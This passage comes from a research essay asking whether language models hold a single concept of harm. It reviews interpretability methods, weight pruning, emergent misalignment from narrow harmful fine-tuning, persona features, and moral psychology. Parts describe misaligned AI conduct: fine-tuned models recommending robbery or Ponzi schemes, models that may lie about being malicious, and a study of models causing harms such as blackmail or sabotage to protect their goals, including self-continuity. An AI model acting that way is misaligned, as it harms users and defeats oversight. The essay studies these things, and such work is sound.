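These findings all concern what activations represent. A model can represent the pain described in a sentence without feeling anything, and *The Pain Axis* says that it has not shown that models consciously experience pain. Anthropic likewise says that the emotion vectors do not tell us whether models feel anything. Asking the model does not help much either. In Ferrara's main experiments, Qwen 2.5 32B never named pain in the 2,880 trials where its activations were steered with the pain direction, although a probe could distinguish pain from sadness almost perfectly.

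### The test that left no kind of pain out

*The Pain Axis* held out individual sentences in its tests but never a whole kind of pain, so all five kinds contributed to the direction each time. Such a direction can succeed on these tests even if the kinds have nothing in common.

Suppose each of five kinds of pain has its own direction of length 1, the directions are at right angles to each other, and the controls average zero. The pooled pain direction is the average of the five. A new sentence about grief scores 0.2 along it and a control scores 0, so the pooled direction separates them if there is little noise. The same is true of the other four kinds. But if the researchers built the direction from only those other four, the sentence about grief would score 0, the same as a control.

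The conversations included new situations, such as gaslighting and repeated rejection of the model's work, but these resemble the humiliation and failure in the original sentences. As with CatQA's categories, a direct test would leave out one kind of pain when finding the direction, then try the direction on that kind. This would be easy because the dataset already sorts its sentences by kind. Until somebody does this, the study is stronger evidence for a direction that covers five kinds of pain than for a general concept of pain.

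### A two-by-two design

The four-way comparison that separates harm from alarming words can also separate harm from intensity. The numbers below are invented average activations for two features:

| Type of text | Example | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and intense | Write a note that will terrify my neighbour into moving out. | 8 | 8 |
| Harmful and dull | Change the dates on these receipts so that I can claim them twice. | 7 | 2 |
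| Harmless and intense | Write a note to the neighbour who carried my son out of a fire. | 2 | 7 |
| Harmless and dull | Sort these receipts by date so that I can claim them. | 1 | 1 |

The usual comparison takes only the first row and the last. It gives 8 − 1 = 7 for both features, so they look equally good as harm features. The full design gives two separate effects:

harm effect = (average of the harmful rows) − (average of the harmless rows)

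intensity effect = (average of the intense rows) − (average of the dull rows)

Feature A has a harm effect of 7.5 − 1.5 = 6 and an intensity effect of 5 − 4 = 1, so it mainly tracks harm. Feature B has a harm effect of 1 and an intensity effect of 6, so it mainly tracks intensity.

The usual comparison fails because the difference between the first and last rows always equals the harm effect plus the intensity effect, here 6 + 1 or 1 + 6. More prompts of the same two types will give a more precise estimate of that sum, but they cannot show how much each effect contributes.

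A feature may also respond only to texts that are both harmful and intense. Suppose a third feature averages 8 on those texts and 1 on everything else. The usual comparison again gives 7, and the harm and intensity effects are both 3.5, so the feature looks like an even mixture of the two. Researchers can detect the difference by calculating the interaction, which is the effect of intensity in harmful texts minus its effect in harmless ones. This is (8 − 1) − (1 − 1) = 7 for the third feature and 0 for A and B. A monitor that used the third feature would not flag the note about the fire, but it would also miss the receipts.

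The intense harmful texts must be as intense as the intense harmless ones, and the dull texts must match in the same way. Suppose that people rate the intense and dull harmful texts 9 and 2 for intensity, and the intense and dull harmless texts 6 and 1. If a feature's activity simply equals the rating, its harm effect is 5.5 − 3.5 = 2, even though it does not track harm. Researchers should therefore have people rate the texts before running them through the model, and replace any that do not match.

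Researchers would also have to repeat the experiment for each meaning of salience. The note about the fire is emotional, but little depends on how well the model writes it, so it can't test for stakes. That test would need an example like the Tylenol overdose in the harmless row, and a test for surprise would need harmless texts that the model predicts poorly.

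## Does changing the model's internals show what a shared feature represents?

Careful comparisons of texts can show when a feature is active, but not what the model does with it. To find that out, researchers have to change the model and see what happens. Unlike an injury to a brain, the change is easy to undo, so they can run the same prompt with and without a given component.

These experiments answer one of the main objections to probes, that the model may never use the information they detect. If changing that information changes the model's answer, the model was presumably using something there, but this result doesn't show what it was using.

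### Relevance and role

Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes behaviour, and its causal role is what it does.

Their example comes from zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one song region in a finch's brain disrupts the bird's singing at once. But if researchers destroy the region, the bird sings badly for a while and then recovers. Sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits further along, which makes the region look more essential to song than it is.

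Removing part of a language model can make that part seem less important than it is. When researchers remove attention heads (components that carry information between tokens), later components partly compensate, by an amount that depends on the input. The measured effect therefore combines the loss of the heads with the response of the rest of the model.

To find a component's role, Hu and colleagues recommend stating what it is supposed to do, then working out which later quantities should change and which should not. For example, removing a concept of harm should affect both the model's refusals and its judgement of whether a plan in a novel would hurt anybody, while removing a refusal mechanism should affect only the refusals. The reply-inversion test applies this logic by checking a judgement as well as a refusal, but steering with category remainders can change that judgement for several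 reasons.

### What each kind of evidence supports

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about models using a three-step ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The first step, association, covers which things occur together. The second, intervention, covers what happens on average when somebody changes something. The third, counterfactuals, covers what would have happened on one particular prompt if its activations had been different. Evidence from one step does not justify a claim on a higher one.

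Applied to harm features, their scheme looks like this:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads harm from a layer | Harm can be decoded there | The model uses that information |
| A label predicts when a unit is active on new texts | The label describes the unit's activity | The unit represents the concept in the label |
| Removing a component reduces refusals on a set of prompts | That removal has that effect on those prompts | The component is the refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new kinds of prompt |

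Even after an intervention, several explanations may still fit the results. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. Similarly, if every harmful prompt in a study is also alarming, deleting a harm feature and deleting an alarm feature may have the same effect on those prompts. Interventions therefore need matched controls as much as probes do.

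In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten well-known papers, including *Scaling Monosemanticity*, and found that none had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims. Five treated a measure of success, such as the effect of an ablation, as support for a causal claim without separating it from those assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so these numbers do not describe the whole field. They illustrate the danger with a case in which researchers changed behaviour by activating the direction they expected to matter, then got the same change from a direction at right angles to it.

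### Deleting the weights behind harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues carried out the most thorough intervention on harm in general. They changed the model's weights, the fixed numbers it learns in training, instead of its activations. They wanted to find out whether some weights matter for writing harmful answers but not for much else.

They began with harmful requests and the harmful answers that each model gave when they had bypassed its refusals. For each answer, they calculated the loss, which is high when the model finds the answer improbable:

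loss = −log P(answer | request)

They then gave every weight *w* a score:

score = *w* × (rate at which the loss rises as *w* increases)

The score estimates how the loss would change if Orgad and colleagues set the weight to zero. For example, if *w* is 0.5 and the loss changes at a rate of −0.2, the score is −0.1, and deleting the weight should raise the loss by about 0.1. The harmful answer would then be less probable, so a negative score means that the weight makes that answer more probable. A positive score means that the weight makes it less probable, and the researchers left those weights unchanged.

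Many weights that support a harmful answer support any answer, because the model needs them for grammar or facts. The researchers therefore calculated a second set of scores on ordinary instructions, this time ignoring the sign, and subtracted one set of weights from the other:

weights to delete = (top weights for harmful answers) − (top weights for ordinary tasks)

The remaining weights made up about 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of each model, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with eight billion parameters. Deleting them sharply reduced harmful answers in Llama 3.1 8B and in two Qwen 2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, even when the researchers had bypassed the models' refusals. When a pruned model could not refuse, it often produced incoherent text instead. The effect varied, though, and in one test on Llama the average harmfulness score fell only from 0.43 to 0.24 on a scale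 from 0 to 1.

Several controls show that the choice of weights mattered:

| Weights deleted | Harmful answers | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| The selected weights | Fall sharply | Mostly intact, with the largest loss in following instructions |
| Random weights of similar size from the same parts of the model | No real change | No real change |
| The next weights in the ranking | Fall, but by less | More damage in Llama, less in the Qwen models |
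| Weights selected for answering trivia questions | Fall roughly in step with factual accuracy | Factual accuracy falls |

The last row shows that the method does not find a separate set of weights for every ability the researchers choose. They could damage harmful answers with little effect on factual recall, but they could not damage factual recall without also damaging harmful answers.

To test whether different harms depend on the same weights, Orgad and colleagues selected weights using one kind of harm, pruned them, and tested the model on another kind. They excluded requests that fit both, such as a request for malware that steals personal data when the pair was malware and privacy violations. Almost every pairing showed strong transfer, so the effect of the malware weights on other harms was typical.

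They also measured directly how far the selected sets overlapped:

overlap = (number of weights in both sets) / (number of weights in either set)

Two sets of 100 weights with 50 in common would have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33. The overlap was substantial between kinds of harm, but almost zero between any kind of harm and the trivia questions.

Trivia is a weak control here because a short factual answer differs from harmful instructions in length, tone and format as well as in harm. Long, harmless instructions in the same style, such as a guide to regrouting a shower, would be a better comparison. Subtracting the weights for ordinary instructions should remove much of what such a guide needs, but the shared weights could still support some feature of harmful answers other than their harmfulness.

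### Writing harm and recognising it

If the deleted weights contained the model's concept of harm, a pruned model should also have trouble recognising harm. Orgad and colleagues tested this by asking models whether requests were harmful and why. The pruned models tended to refuse these questions too, so the figures below come from tests that bypassed refusals:

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B, before and after | Qwen 2.5 14B, before and after |
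|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Harmful requests that the model called harmful | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests that the model called harmful | 2% → 32% | 0% → 8% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |

The pruned models had almost lost the ability to fulfil harmful requests, but they could still recognise most of them and explain the danger. The weights that mattered most for writing, refusing, explaining and detecting harm were also largely different, with an overlap below 0.033 for every pair of abilities.

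This is good evidence that the shared weights don't represent a concept of harm. They seem to help produce certain answers, whereas a harm feature that is active on a user's request is part of how the model processes the request. A model could use the same weights to produce different kinds of harmful answers without having a shared concept of harm, or have such a concept without sharing those weights.

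However, pruning did make Llama worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The pruned model called almost a third of the harmless requests harmful, compared with 2 percent before. The overall detection score, which averages accuracy on harmful and harmless requests, fell only from about 98 to 84 percent, and it doesn't show that the new errors were mostly false alarms. Deleting the weights seems to have made the model more inclined to label requests harmful, as well as less capable of harm.

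### A boundary learned in training

The same pattern appeared when Orgad and colleagues gave the models only harmless requests for financial advice. Llama refused 2.3 percent of them before pruning and 70.1 percent afterwards. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of them after pruning but began to apologise first, and the 14-billion-parameter model did so in 73 percent of cases.

This is consistent with refusal training having created a boundary around certain topics, since ordinary financial questions are close to forbidden ones such as insider trading. Refusal may explain why these particular weights go together, but it is not the whole explanation, because harmful answers stayed rare when the pruned model could not refuse.

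Comparisons between stages of training support this. Orgad and colleagues measured how far they could reduce harmful answers while losing no more than five percentage points of accuracy on trivia. The best reduction was 47.5 percent in the version of Llama without safety training and 92.2 percent in the safety-trained version.

They also studied OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers have published versions from successive stages of training. With a limit of ten percentage points and refusals more thoroughly bypassed, the best reduction was only 38.5 percent after the model had learned from example answers. It rose to 94.1 percent after the next stage, in which the model learned to prefer some answers to others. Pruning mostly made the model refuse more at the earlier stage, and the researchers could damage its ability to write harmful answers only at the later one.

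The Qwen models are exceptions to this pattern. Their harmful and ordinary abilities were already highly separable after pretraining, perhaps because their pretraining data included examples of refusals, which the models sometimes produced. OLMo's training stages also differ in more than safety training, and Orgad and colleagues say that isolating the cause would take a more controlled experiment. Still, if harmful and ordinary abilities separate mainly through safety training, the compact set of weights may reflect what developers taught the model not to write, and those harms need not form a natural group.

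Deletion also shows only that the weights are necessary. Orgad and colleagues point out that they are not sufficient, because a model that keeps only these weights collapses. A part can be necessary without being the mechanism, as a battery is for driving a car. Even the claim of necessity needs some qualification, because the pruned models still had the knowledge to write harmful answers, and further training partly restored their ability to do so.

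The paper's new title reflects these limits. The version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, is called *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*. The later version's title replaces "unified" with "shared across harm types".

Suppose writing malware needs components A, B and C, and writing hate speech needs A, D and E. Deleting A will stop both, even though their other components are different. A unified mechanism would have to use largely the same components, working together in the same way, for every harm. If deleting a component disrupts several harmful abilities, that supports the claim that they share a component but leaves open whether they share a unified mechanism.

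### When one narrow harm spreads

Training can also change a model's internals, and one such change seemed to be strong evidence for a general representation of harm. In 2025, Betley and others trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment.

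Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme.

If training on one harm strengthened a general harm feature, the model would produce other harms too. To find what had changed, the OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million units. They compared each unit's activity before and after the harmful training and selected 1,000 units whose activity had risen. They then steered the original model with each one and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

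The strongest was the "toxic persona" unit. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Its activity also separated every misaligned model examined from every aligned one. In some mixtures of good and bad training data, its activity rose when only 5 percent of the data was bad, even though the model did not yet misbehave in tests.

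These results establish causal relevance and are consistent with the label "harm", but other evidence fits that label less well. The texts that most strongly activated the unit were mostly quotations from morally questionable characters, and steering with it made the model talk like a comic villain. Of the other nine units, six concerned sarcasm or similar tones, including satirical bad advice and scathing reviews, and three concerned fiction or first-person narrative. A scathing film review harms nobody, so a unit for that tone doesn't fit easily into a concept of harm.

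The toxic persona unit led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a unit for sarcasm and satire could cause factual errors. The OpenAI team suggest that the model learns many characters from its pretraining text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source of such features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text related to the features that controlled misalignment, and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful intentions. Some of the features were also related to deception and manipulation, so a theatrical tone does not fully explain the results.

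### Do different models go bad in the same direction?

More evidence comes from models trained on different narrow harms. Soligo and others (2025) calculated a misalignment direction for each model, using differences of means. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that most of the cosines between these directions were above 0.8. Like the similar directions for different harmful prompts, these high cosines look like a sign of one underlying concept.

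Li and colleagues then tried a wider range of training data. One dataset contained harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, which also causes emergent misalignment. They rewrote some of the datasets as computer code while keeping the content. The cosines below are averages across layers:

| Training data of the two models | Model family | Cosine between directions |
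|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice; risky financial advice | Olmo | 0.77 |
| Bad medical advice; insecure code | Olmo | −0.04 |
| Bad medical advice; unpopular tastes | Qwen | 0.80 |
| Bad medical advice; the same advice as code | Qwen | 0.46 |
| Bad medical advice; unpopular tastes as code | Qwen | −0.12 |

The similarity depends more on the format of the training data than on its harmfulness. Bad medical advice is similar in this sense to bad taste in music, but not to insecure code, which is much more harmful than bad taste in music.

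Some of the low cosines could be noise, because training on code produced less misalignment and so probably gave less reliable directions. But noise is a poor explanation for another result. The model with bad medical training gave misaligned answers 4.48 percent of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30 percent, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28 percent.

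The shared part may be a set of components instead of a direction. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of a small Qwen model on harmful advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. For each copy, they found the five attention heads that moved activations most towards its misalignment direction. Three of the 368 candidate heads appeared on all three lists.

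They then replaced the output of each copy's five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the selected heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between copies, which is better evidence of a common role than their location alone. But the final tests used only nine prompts, and all three datasets consist of advice. Given Li and colleagues' results, the obvious next step is to test a copy trained on insecure code. Haseeb and Tahir also note that their directions may include differences in the content or style of the answers.

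### Two shared mechanisms

Orgad and colleagues also applied their deletion method to emergent misalignment. They selected weights that supported bad answers in one narrow subject and deleted them from the original model before training it on bad advice. The pruned model still learned to give the bad advice, but misalignment spread much less to other subjects. In most cases, deleting weights selected with one subject also reduced the spread from another.

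They then repeated the training with models from which they had deleted the weights for harmful answers. If one harm mechanism caused both phenomena, this deletion should have worked about as well, but it reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally and by much less.

So these models contain at least two sets of weights with effects across different harms, and deleting one set has little of the effect of deleting the other. This is hard to reconcile with a single mechanism for harm. The ICML abstract proposed that the compact weights for harmful content explain emergent misalignment, but the later version treats the two as distinct.

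Evidence about safety training supports the same conclusion. Harmful and ordinary abilities became separable mainly in safety-trained models, but the OpenAI team found similar emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse. This finding also challenges *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which proposes that narrow training weakens directions that keep the model safe across many subjects. Loss of safety training cannot be the whole explanation in a model that never had it, though the model had still learned to be a helpful assistant and could have lost some of that.

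### Harm or a villainous character?

Many of the features behind emergent misalignment are better described as representing a villain than as representing harm, but the villain is not very consistent. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained a Qwen model on six kinds of bad data and asked each version whether it resembled an aligned AI system or a misaligned one. Versions trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned system at least 96 percent of the time. Versions trained on insecure code, or on bad legal or security advice, always chose the aligned system, although they also gave many harmful answers.

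A malicious model might lie about being malicious, but the second group also tended to reject their own harmful answers when they had to pick which of two answers they would be more likely to give. Weckauff and colleagues conclude that training on bad data does not produce a single malicious character.

Li and colleagues reject the idea of a general evil persona. They found that a prompt produced more evil answers the closer its activations were to those of the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil. When they instructed the original models to be evil, the average correlation was −0.08, though it was −0.66 in one model and 0.69 in another. But a persona could be easier to bring out in some contexts than in others, so their result counts against an evil persona that is always present, not against one that appears mainly in contexts similar to the training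 data.

Answer length is another possible artefact. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover from misalignment after only a few good examples, and traces much of this quick recovery to differences in the length of the training answers. Any feature that changed along with the recovery might have been tracking length.

To separate harm from character, researchers need texts that contain one without the other:

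| Text | A harm feature | A villain feature |
|---|---|---|
| A toxicologist's calm report on a fatal poisoning | Active | Inactive |
| A pantomime villain ordering soup | Inactive | Active |
| An assistant explaining why it will not help with a fraud | Active | Inactive |
| A villain gloating about a poisoning | Active | Active |

The strongest examples for the toxic persona unit resemble the last row, so they can't be used to distinguish between the two readings. The units for sarcasm and scathing reviews are closer to the second row, which is evidence that they represent character or tone.

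Steering can also test whether a feature represents a villain or harm. Researchers could add the toxic persona direction and ask the model to order soup, then ask it whether a list of plans would hurt anybody. If the direction represents a villain, the order should sound sinister, but the model's judgement of the plans should stay mostly intact because a competent villain knows which plans are harmful. If it represents harm, the model should judge harmless plans to be dangerous but order soup much as it normally would.

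## Is harm one concept in the first place?

Researchers who look for a unified harm concept in a model assume that one concept could cover every harm, which is not obvious. A virus destroys files, a racist post degrades a group, and tax fraud takes a little from everybody, most of whom never notice. Adult content, which is also on CatQA's list, may involve only consenting adults. If people have no single concept that covers all of these, a model that learned from their writing may not have one either.

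Different harms might form one concept because each has a victim, someone who suffers because of what someone else did. Psychologists have long argued about whether all moral judgement depends on this idea. They study wrongness, which differs from harm (an earthquake is harmful but not wrong), but their debate is relevant here because the lists of harms for language models consist mostly of requests for help with wrongdoing.

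### One template or several concerns

The psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein think a single template underlies moral judgement. In their theory of dyadic morality, an act seems wrong to the extent that people perceive an agent intentionally causing damage to a vulnerable victim. The theory concerns perceived harm, so a believer who thinks blasphemy damages children's souls sees harm where an atheist sees none.

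According to moral foundations theory, people have several distinct moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (some versions add liberty). Only care is directly about suffering. *Perceived offensiveness to the self, not that to others* summarises the evolutionary argument for the theory, which is that our ancestors had to solve different problems, such as looking after children, catching cheats and avoiding infection, so we should expect them to have evolved different psychological systems.

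The best evidence for separate moral concerns is that many people condemn acts without victims, such as sex between adult siblings in a story that rules out pregnancy, coercion and regret. *Harming Ourselves and Defiling Others* suggests that emotions differ too, with people tending to respond to harm with anger and to violations of purity with disgust.

Gray and Schein reply that these wrongs do have victims in the minds of the people who condemn them. In a 2014 paper with a colleague, they argued that people who see a wrong automatically perceive somebody suffering from it, even if they are told that nobody does. This is a good reply if the perceived suffering causes the condemnation. But people may condemn the act first and look for a victim afterwards, as defenders of moral foundations theory suspect. "Harm" could also become so broad, covering souls and nations as well as bodies, that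 no moral judgement could count against Gray and Schein's theory.

The emotional evidence also has a weakness, because purity violations often involve disgusting things. *Moral Violations and the Experience of Disgust and Anger* (Oaten, Stevenson and colleagues, 2018), a brain-imaging study of 22 people, found that ordinary disgust and moral disgust activated overlapping regions only because the stories for both contained disgusting material. Some of the disgust people feel at impure acts may therefore be a response to bodily details rather than the product of a separate moral system.

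### Harm, dishonesty and disgust in the scanner

In *Is Morality Unified?* (2011), Parkinson, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues compared physical harm, dishonesty and sexual disgust, three kinds of wrongdoing that correspond roughly to three of CatQA's categories. In the scanner, 38 adults read stories of about 45 words and judged whether the main character's action was wrong. There were 14 stories of each kind and 14 neutral ones.

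The researchers used a moral story only if at least 80 percent of pilot volunteers placed it in its intended category and no more than 20 percent placed it in either of the others. Between 30 and 70 percent also had to consider the action wrong, so that the same stories would produce both verdicts.

The main analysis compared the actions each volunteer judged wrong with the neutral stories. Physical harm activated areas associated with understanding actions. Dishonesty activated areas associated with thinking about other people's beliefs, and disgust activated areas associated with emotion, including the amygdala. All three activated only one area in common, about the volume of a 9-millimetre cube, in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex (the upper middle part of the front of the brain).

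That area was also more active for harmful and dishonest actions that the volunteers judged not wrong than for neutral stories, so it was not a detector of wrongness. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that it may respond to ambiguity, since they had chosen moral stories that divided opinion and neutral stories that did not. The area is also often active when people think about themselves or others.

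The differences between the three kinds of wrongdoing are also hard to interpret. A story about a beating describes movements, a story about a lie describes beliefs, and a story about incest is upsetting to read. We would expect different brain activity for these stories even if a single process judged all of them. Within each category, the researchers found no significant difference between actions judged wrong and actions judged not wrong, although they had limited statistical power to find one. They conclude that the differences between categories depended mainly on the content of the stories.

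The selection of stories also made it hard for the dyadic theory to succeed. Pilot volunteers said whether each act caused harm in the exact circumstances described, and the researchers discarded any disgusting act that too many volunteers called harmful. Gray and Schein's theory is about harm that people perceive intuitively, which this question was likely to miss.

Different wrongs could be processed separately at first and still share a later stage. *Modulation of incentivized dishonesty by disgust facial expressions* reports that disgust cues had indistinguishable effects on people's decisions about harm and about dishonesty. The paper suggests that the effect occurs late in the decision, but gives general arousal as another possible explanation.

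### Moral foundations in the scanner

Hopp, Amir and colleagues (2023) tested moral foundations theory directly in *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology*. They had 64 people read short descriptions of acts and rate how wrong each act was. Each act violated either one of the moral foundations or only a social convention. UC Santa Barbara's *Moral reasoning displays characteristic patterns in the brain* gives cheating on a test as an example of a moral violation and drinking coffee with a spoon as an example of an unconventional act.

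Moral violations of all kinds activated a common network more than breaches of convention did, and this network overlapped strongly with the one people use to think about other minds. But a classifier trained on detailed patterns of activity could identify which moral foundation a person was judging. Frederic Hopp compared this to a brain region that responds to pictures of both faces and houses, with a different pattern of activity for each. He thought the results made the two theories more compatible than they seem.

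A later paper provides stronger evidence for something common. Hopp, Youk and colleagues, in *A sensitive and specific neural signature robustly predicts graded computations*, trained a model to predict from brain activity how wrong a person would rate a violation. For seven kinds of moral violation, the average correlation between predictions and ratings ranged from 0.77 to 0.90, but for breaches of convention it was only 0.20. (People probably rate most of those as barely wrong, which leaves little variation to predict.)

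The researchers also checked whether the wrongness signature was simply detecting negative emotion. Its output was almost unrelated to how unpleasant or disgusting people found pictures, with average correlations of 0.02 and 0.07. However, an existing brain signature of negative emotion predicted wrongness ratings with average correlations of 0.41 to 0.79 in the four groups tested. The wrongness signature therefore doesn't just measure negative emotion, but the two are related.

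The signature worked less well on individual stories. In two of the three later groups, it significantly predicted which stories people would rate worse only for sanctity violations. This may be partly due to low statistical power, since there were so few stories of each kind.

### Why a shared region cannot settle the argument

Both theories can explain both of the main imaging results:

| Result | Dyadic theory | Moral foundations theory |
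|---|---|---|
| All moral violations activate some of the same regions | These regions help people to perceive an agent harming a victim | Judging any violation requires thinking about people's minds |
| Different violations produce different patterns | Different harms have different content | Different concerns have their own systems |

Neither result is much more probable under one theory than under the other, so by Bayes' rule neither changes the odds much. The same pattern appears when people have no moral task. Chen et al. (2025) had people watch a feature film and found marked differences between the brain activity associated with virtue, vice, hierarchy and rebellion, along with some common regions.

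The shared regions may not be specific to morality. Theriault, Waytz and colleagues (2017) found that moral claims and statements of mere preference both activated the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, apparently because both tend to make people think about mental states. A preference, such as liking a flavor of ice cream, need not involve harm, so activity in this region is poor evidence of perceived harm.

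A better test would separate wrongness from perceived harm. Suppose somebody burns a national flag alone in a cellar. Among people who consider this equally wrong, some will think it hurts their country or its veterans, and others will think it hurts nobody. If the activity that predicts wrongness depends on perceived harm, it should be weaker in the second group. If loyalty is a separate concern, the activity may be just as strong in both groups.

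### Moral foundations in 14 language models

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for the same foundations in seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and in the further-trained version of each. The models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters.

The researchers began with a standard set of one-sentence stories, such as one about a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a play. They had another language model expand these to a little over 200 stories for each of the five foundations and for social norms. For each foundation, they then computed two kinds of difference of means from the activations at the last token:

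foundation against the rest = (average for care) − (average for other foundations)

foundation against norms = (average for care) − (average for breaches of social norms)

To test the directions on ordinary writing, they used Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. For every foundation in every base model, posts expressing the foundation scored higher along its norm-based direction than non-moral posts did. The separation was modest. The median rate at which a direction ranked a post expressing its foundation above a non-moral one ranged from 56 percent for loyalty to 61 percent for authority across the base models, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

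Even these figures are somewhat inflated, because they come from the best-separated layer in each case, chosen only from layers where the direction gave the expected order. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a third of the layers gave the opposite order on average. Further training reduced this to 4 percent.

Yu and colleagues also identified the sparse autoencoder units closest to each norm-based direction and had GPT-5.1 describe them. Some descriptions fit the foundations well, such as "graphic descriptions of extreme suffering and atrocity" for care. Others suggest a topic more than a moral concern. For example, one authority unit concerns job titles containing "assistant", and one fairness unit concerns the quality of evidence in studies. They found no confident match for loyalty in this pass.

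Finally, they steered each model along the norm-based directions while it answered a questionnaire about moral values. Adding a foundation's direction raised the model's score for that foundation, and subtracting it lowered the score. The change was nearly linear for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation.

### Do these results favour several concerns?

Yu and colleagues conclude that models separate morality into several irreducible dimensions instead of a single continuum of harm, and that this supports pluralist theories. Directions that contrast moral foundations with one another can't support this conclusion, because subtracting to get the contrast cancels whatever the foundations share, including any common representation of harm.

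These contrasts don't fit moral foundations theory especially well either. The theory groups loyalty and authority with sanctity, and fairness with care. In all 14 models, loyalty and authority were almost indistinguishable. In 12 of them, sanctity was separate from both, and fairness was closer to authority than to care. Yu and colleagues say these patterns do not directly test the theory as an account of human morality.

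The directions built against social norms are more useful, because subtracting ordinary breaches of convention leaves anything that only moral violations share. The stories for each foundation had similar lengths and were not consistently more negative in wording than the social-norm stories, so a simple difference in tone is an unlikely explanation.

But these tests don't show that the five directions are distinct. If all five were the same direction, one that separated moral violations from everything else, it would still rank care, sanctity and loyalty posts above non-moral posts. The obvious check is to compute the cosine between each pair of norm-based directions, but Yu and colleagues do not report these cosines. High values would suggest that the directions have a large part in common.

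The main steering results have the same gap. They show how each direction changed the score for its own foundation, but not whether it also changed the other four scores. A direction that made a model give more weight to morality in general, or merely choose higher ratings, would pass this test for all five foundations.

A more specific test steered the models along a direction from authority towards care. This should raise some scores on a separate questionnaire about values, such as concern for others' welfare, and lower others, such as conformity. The changes had the predicted sign in 76 percent of cases, which a general tendency towards higher ratings can't explain. This is reasonable evidence that the models distinguish care from authority.

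Gray and Schein could accept this result, because their theory is that perceived harm makes both bullying and disobedience seem wrong, not that the two are the same. Testing this theory would require varying perceived harm within each foundation. Yu and colleagues list how their directions relate to the dyadic theory as an open question.

### Twenty-two harms on one scale

Other evidence seems to favour a single concept. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) asked Qwen 2.5 32B to compare 22 harms in pairs and say which was more severe. The harms included deception, impersonation, sabotage and blackmail, and ranged from sending an internal meeting schedule to an outsider to cancelling an emergency dispatch and leaving somebody to die.

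The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each harm *i* a single number *vᵢ* for its severity:

P(model calls harm *i* worse than harm *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*vᵢ* − *vⱼ*))

If two harms have the same severity, the model calls each one worse with probability 0.5. If one is two points higher, the model calls it worse with probability 0.88. The order of the fitted numbers agreed with the model's preference for 98 percent of the pairs. No single scale would have fit if the model had called blackmail worse than sabotage, sabotage worse than fraud, and fraud worse than blackmail.

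Jaipersaud and Creager then used the scale to predict how the model would choose when it could protect a goal only by causing harm. The importance of the goal and the severity of the harm together explained 56 percent of the variation in held-out cases. Accounting for the category of harm, such as deception or coercion, raised this only to 59 percent. The model therefore seems to weigh very different harms against goals in much the same way.

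However, a common scale for choice doesn't have to come from a common representation. A haircut and a sack of rice may both cost 20 dollars, but that only means people will exchange the same amount for them, not that the two are alike.

The same can happen inside a model. Suppose that it represents bodily injury and financial loss as two separate numbers, and calculates severity only when it has to compare harms:

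severity = 3 × injury + 1 × loss

A burn with a small medical bill, at (1, 2), and a large theft, at (0, 5), both have a severity of 5. The model ranks every harm consistently, although the burn and the theft have little in common before the final calculation. Jaipersaud and Creager measured the probabilities of the model's answers, not its activations, so their results cannot show where or how the model combines different harms.

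In the same study, the method also placed 14 goals on a scale of importance, and the order agreed with 99 percent of the model's choices. The goals included avoiding ten minutes offline, serving American interests and saving a hundred lives. It would be strange to infer that the model has one concept that unites them, beyond the concept of a goal.

Researchers could look for a direction in the activations that predicts how severe a harm is, then test it on a category of harm not used to fit it and on harmless decisions with high stakes.

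### Three grades of unity

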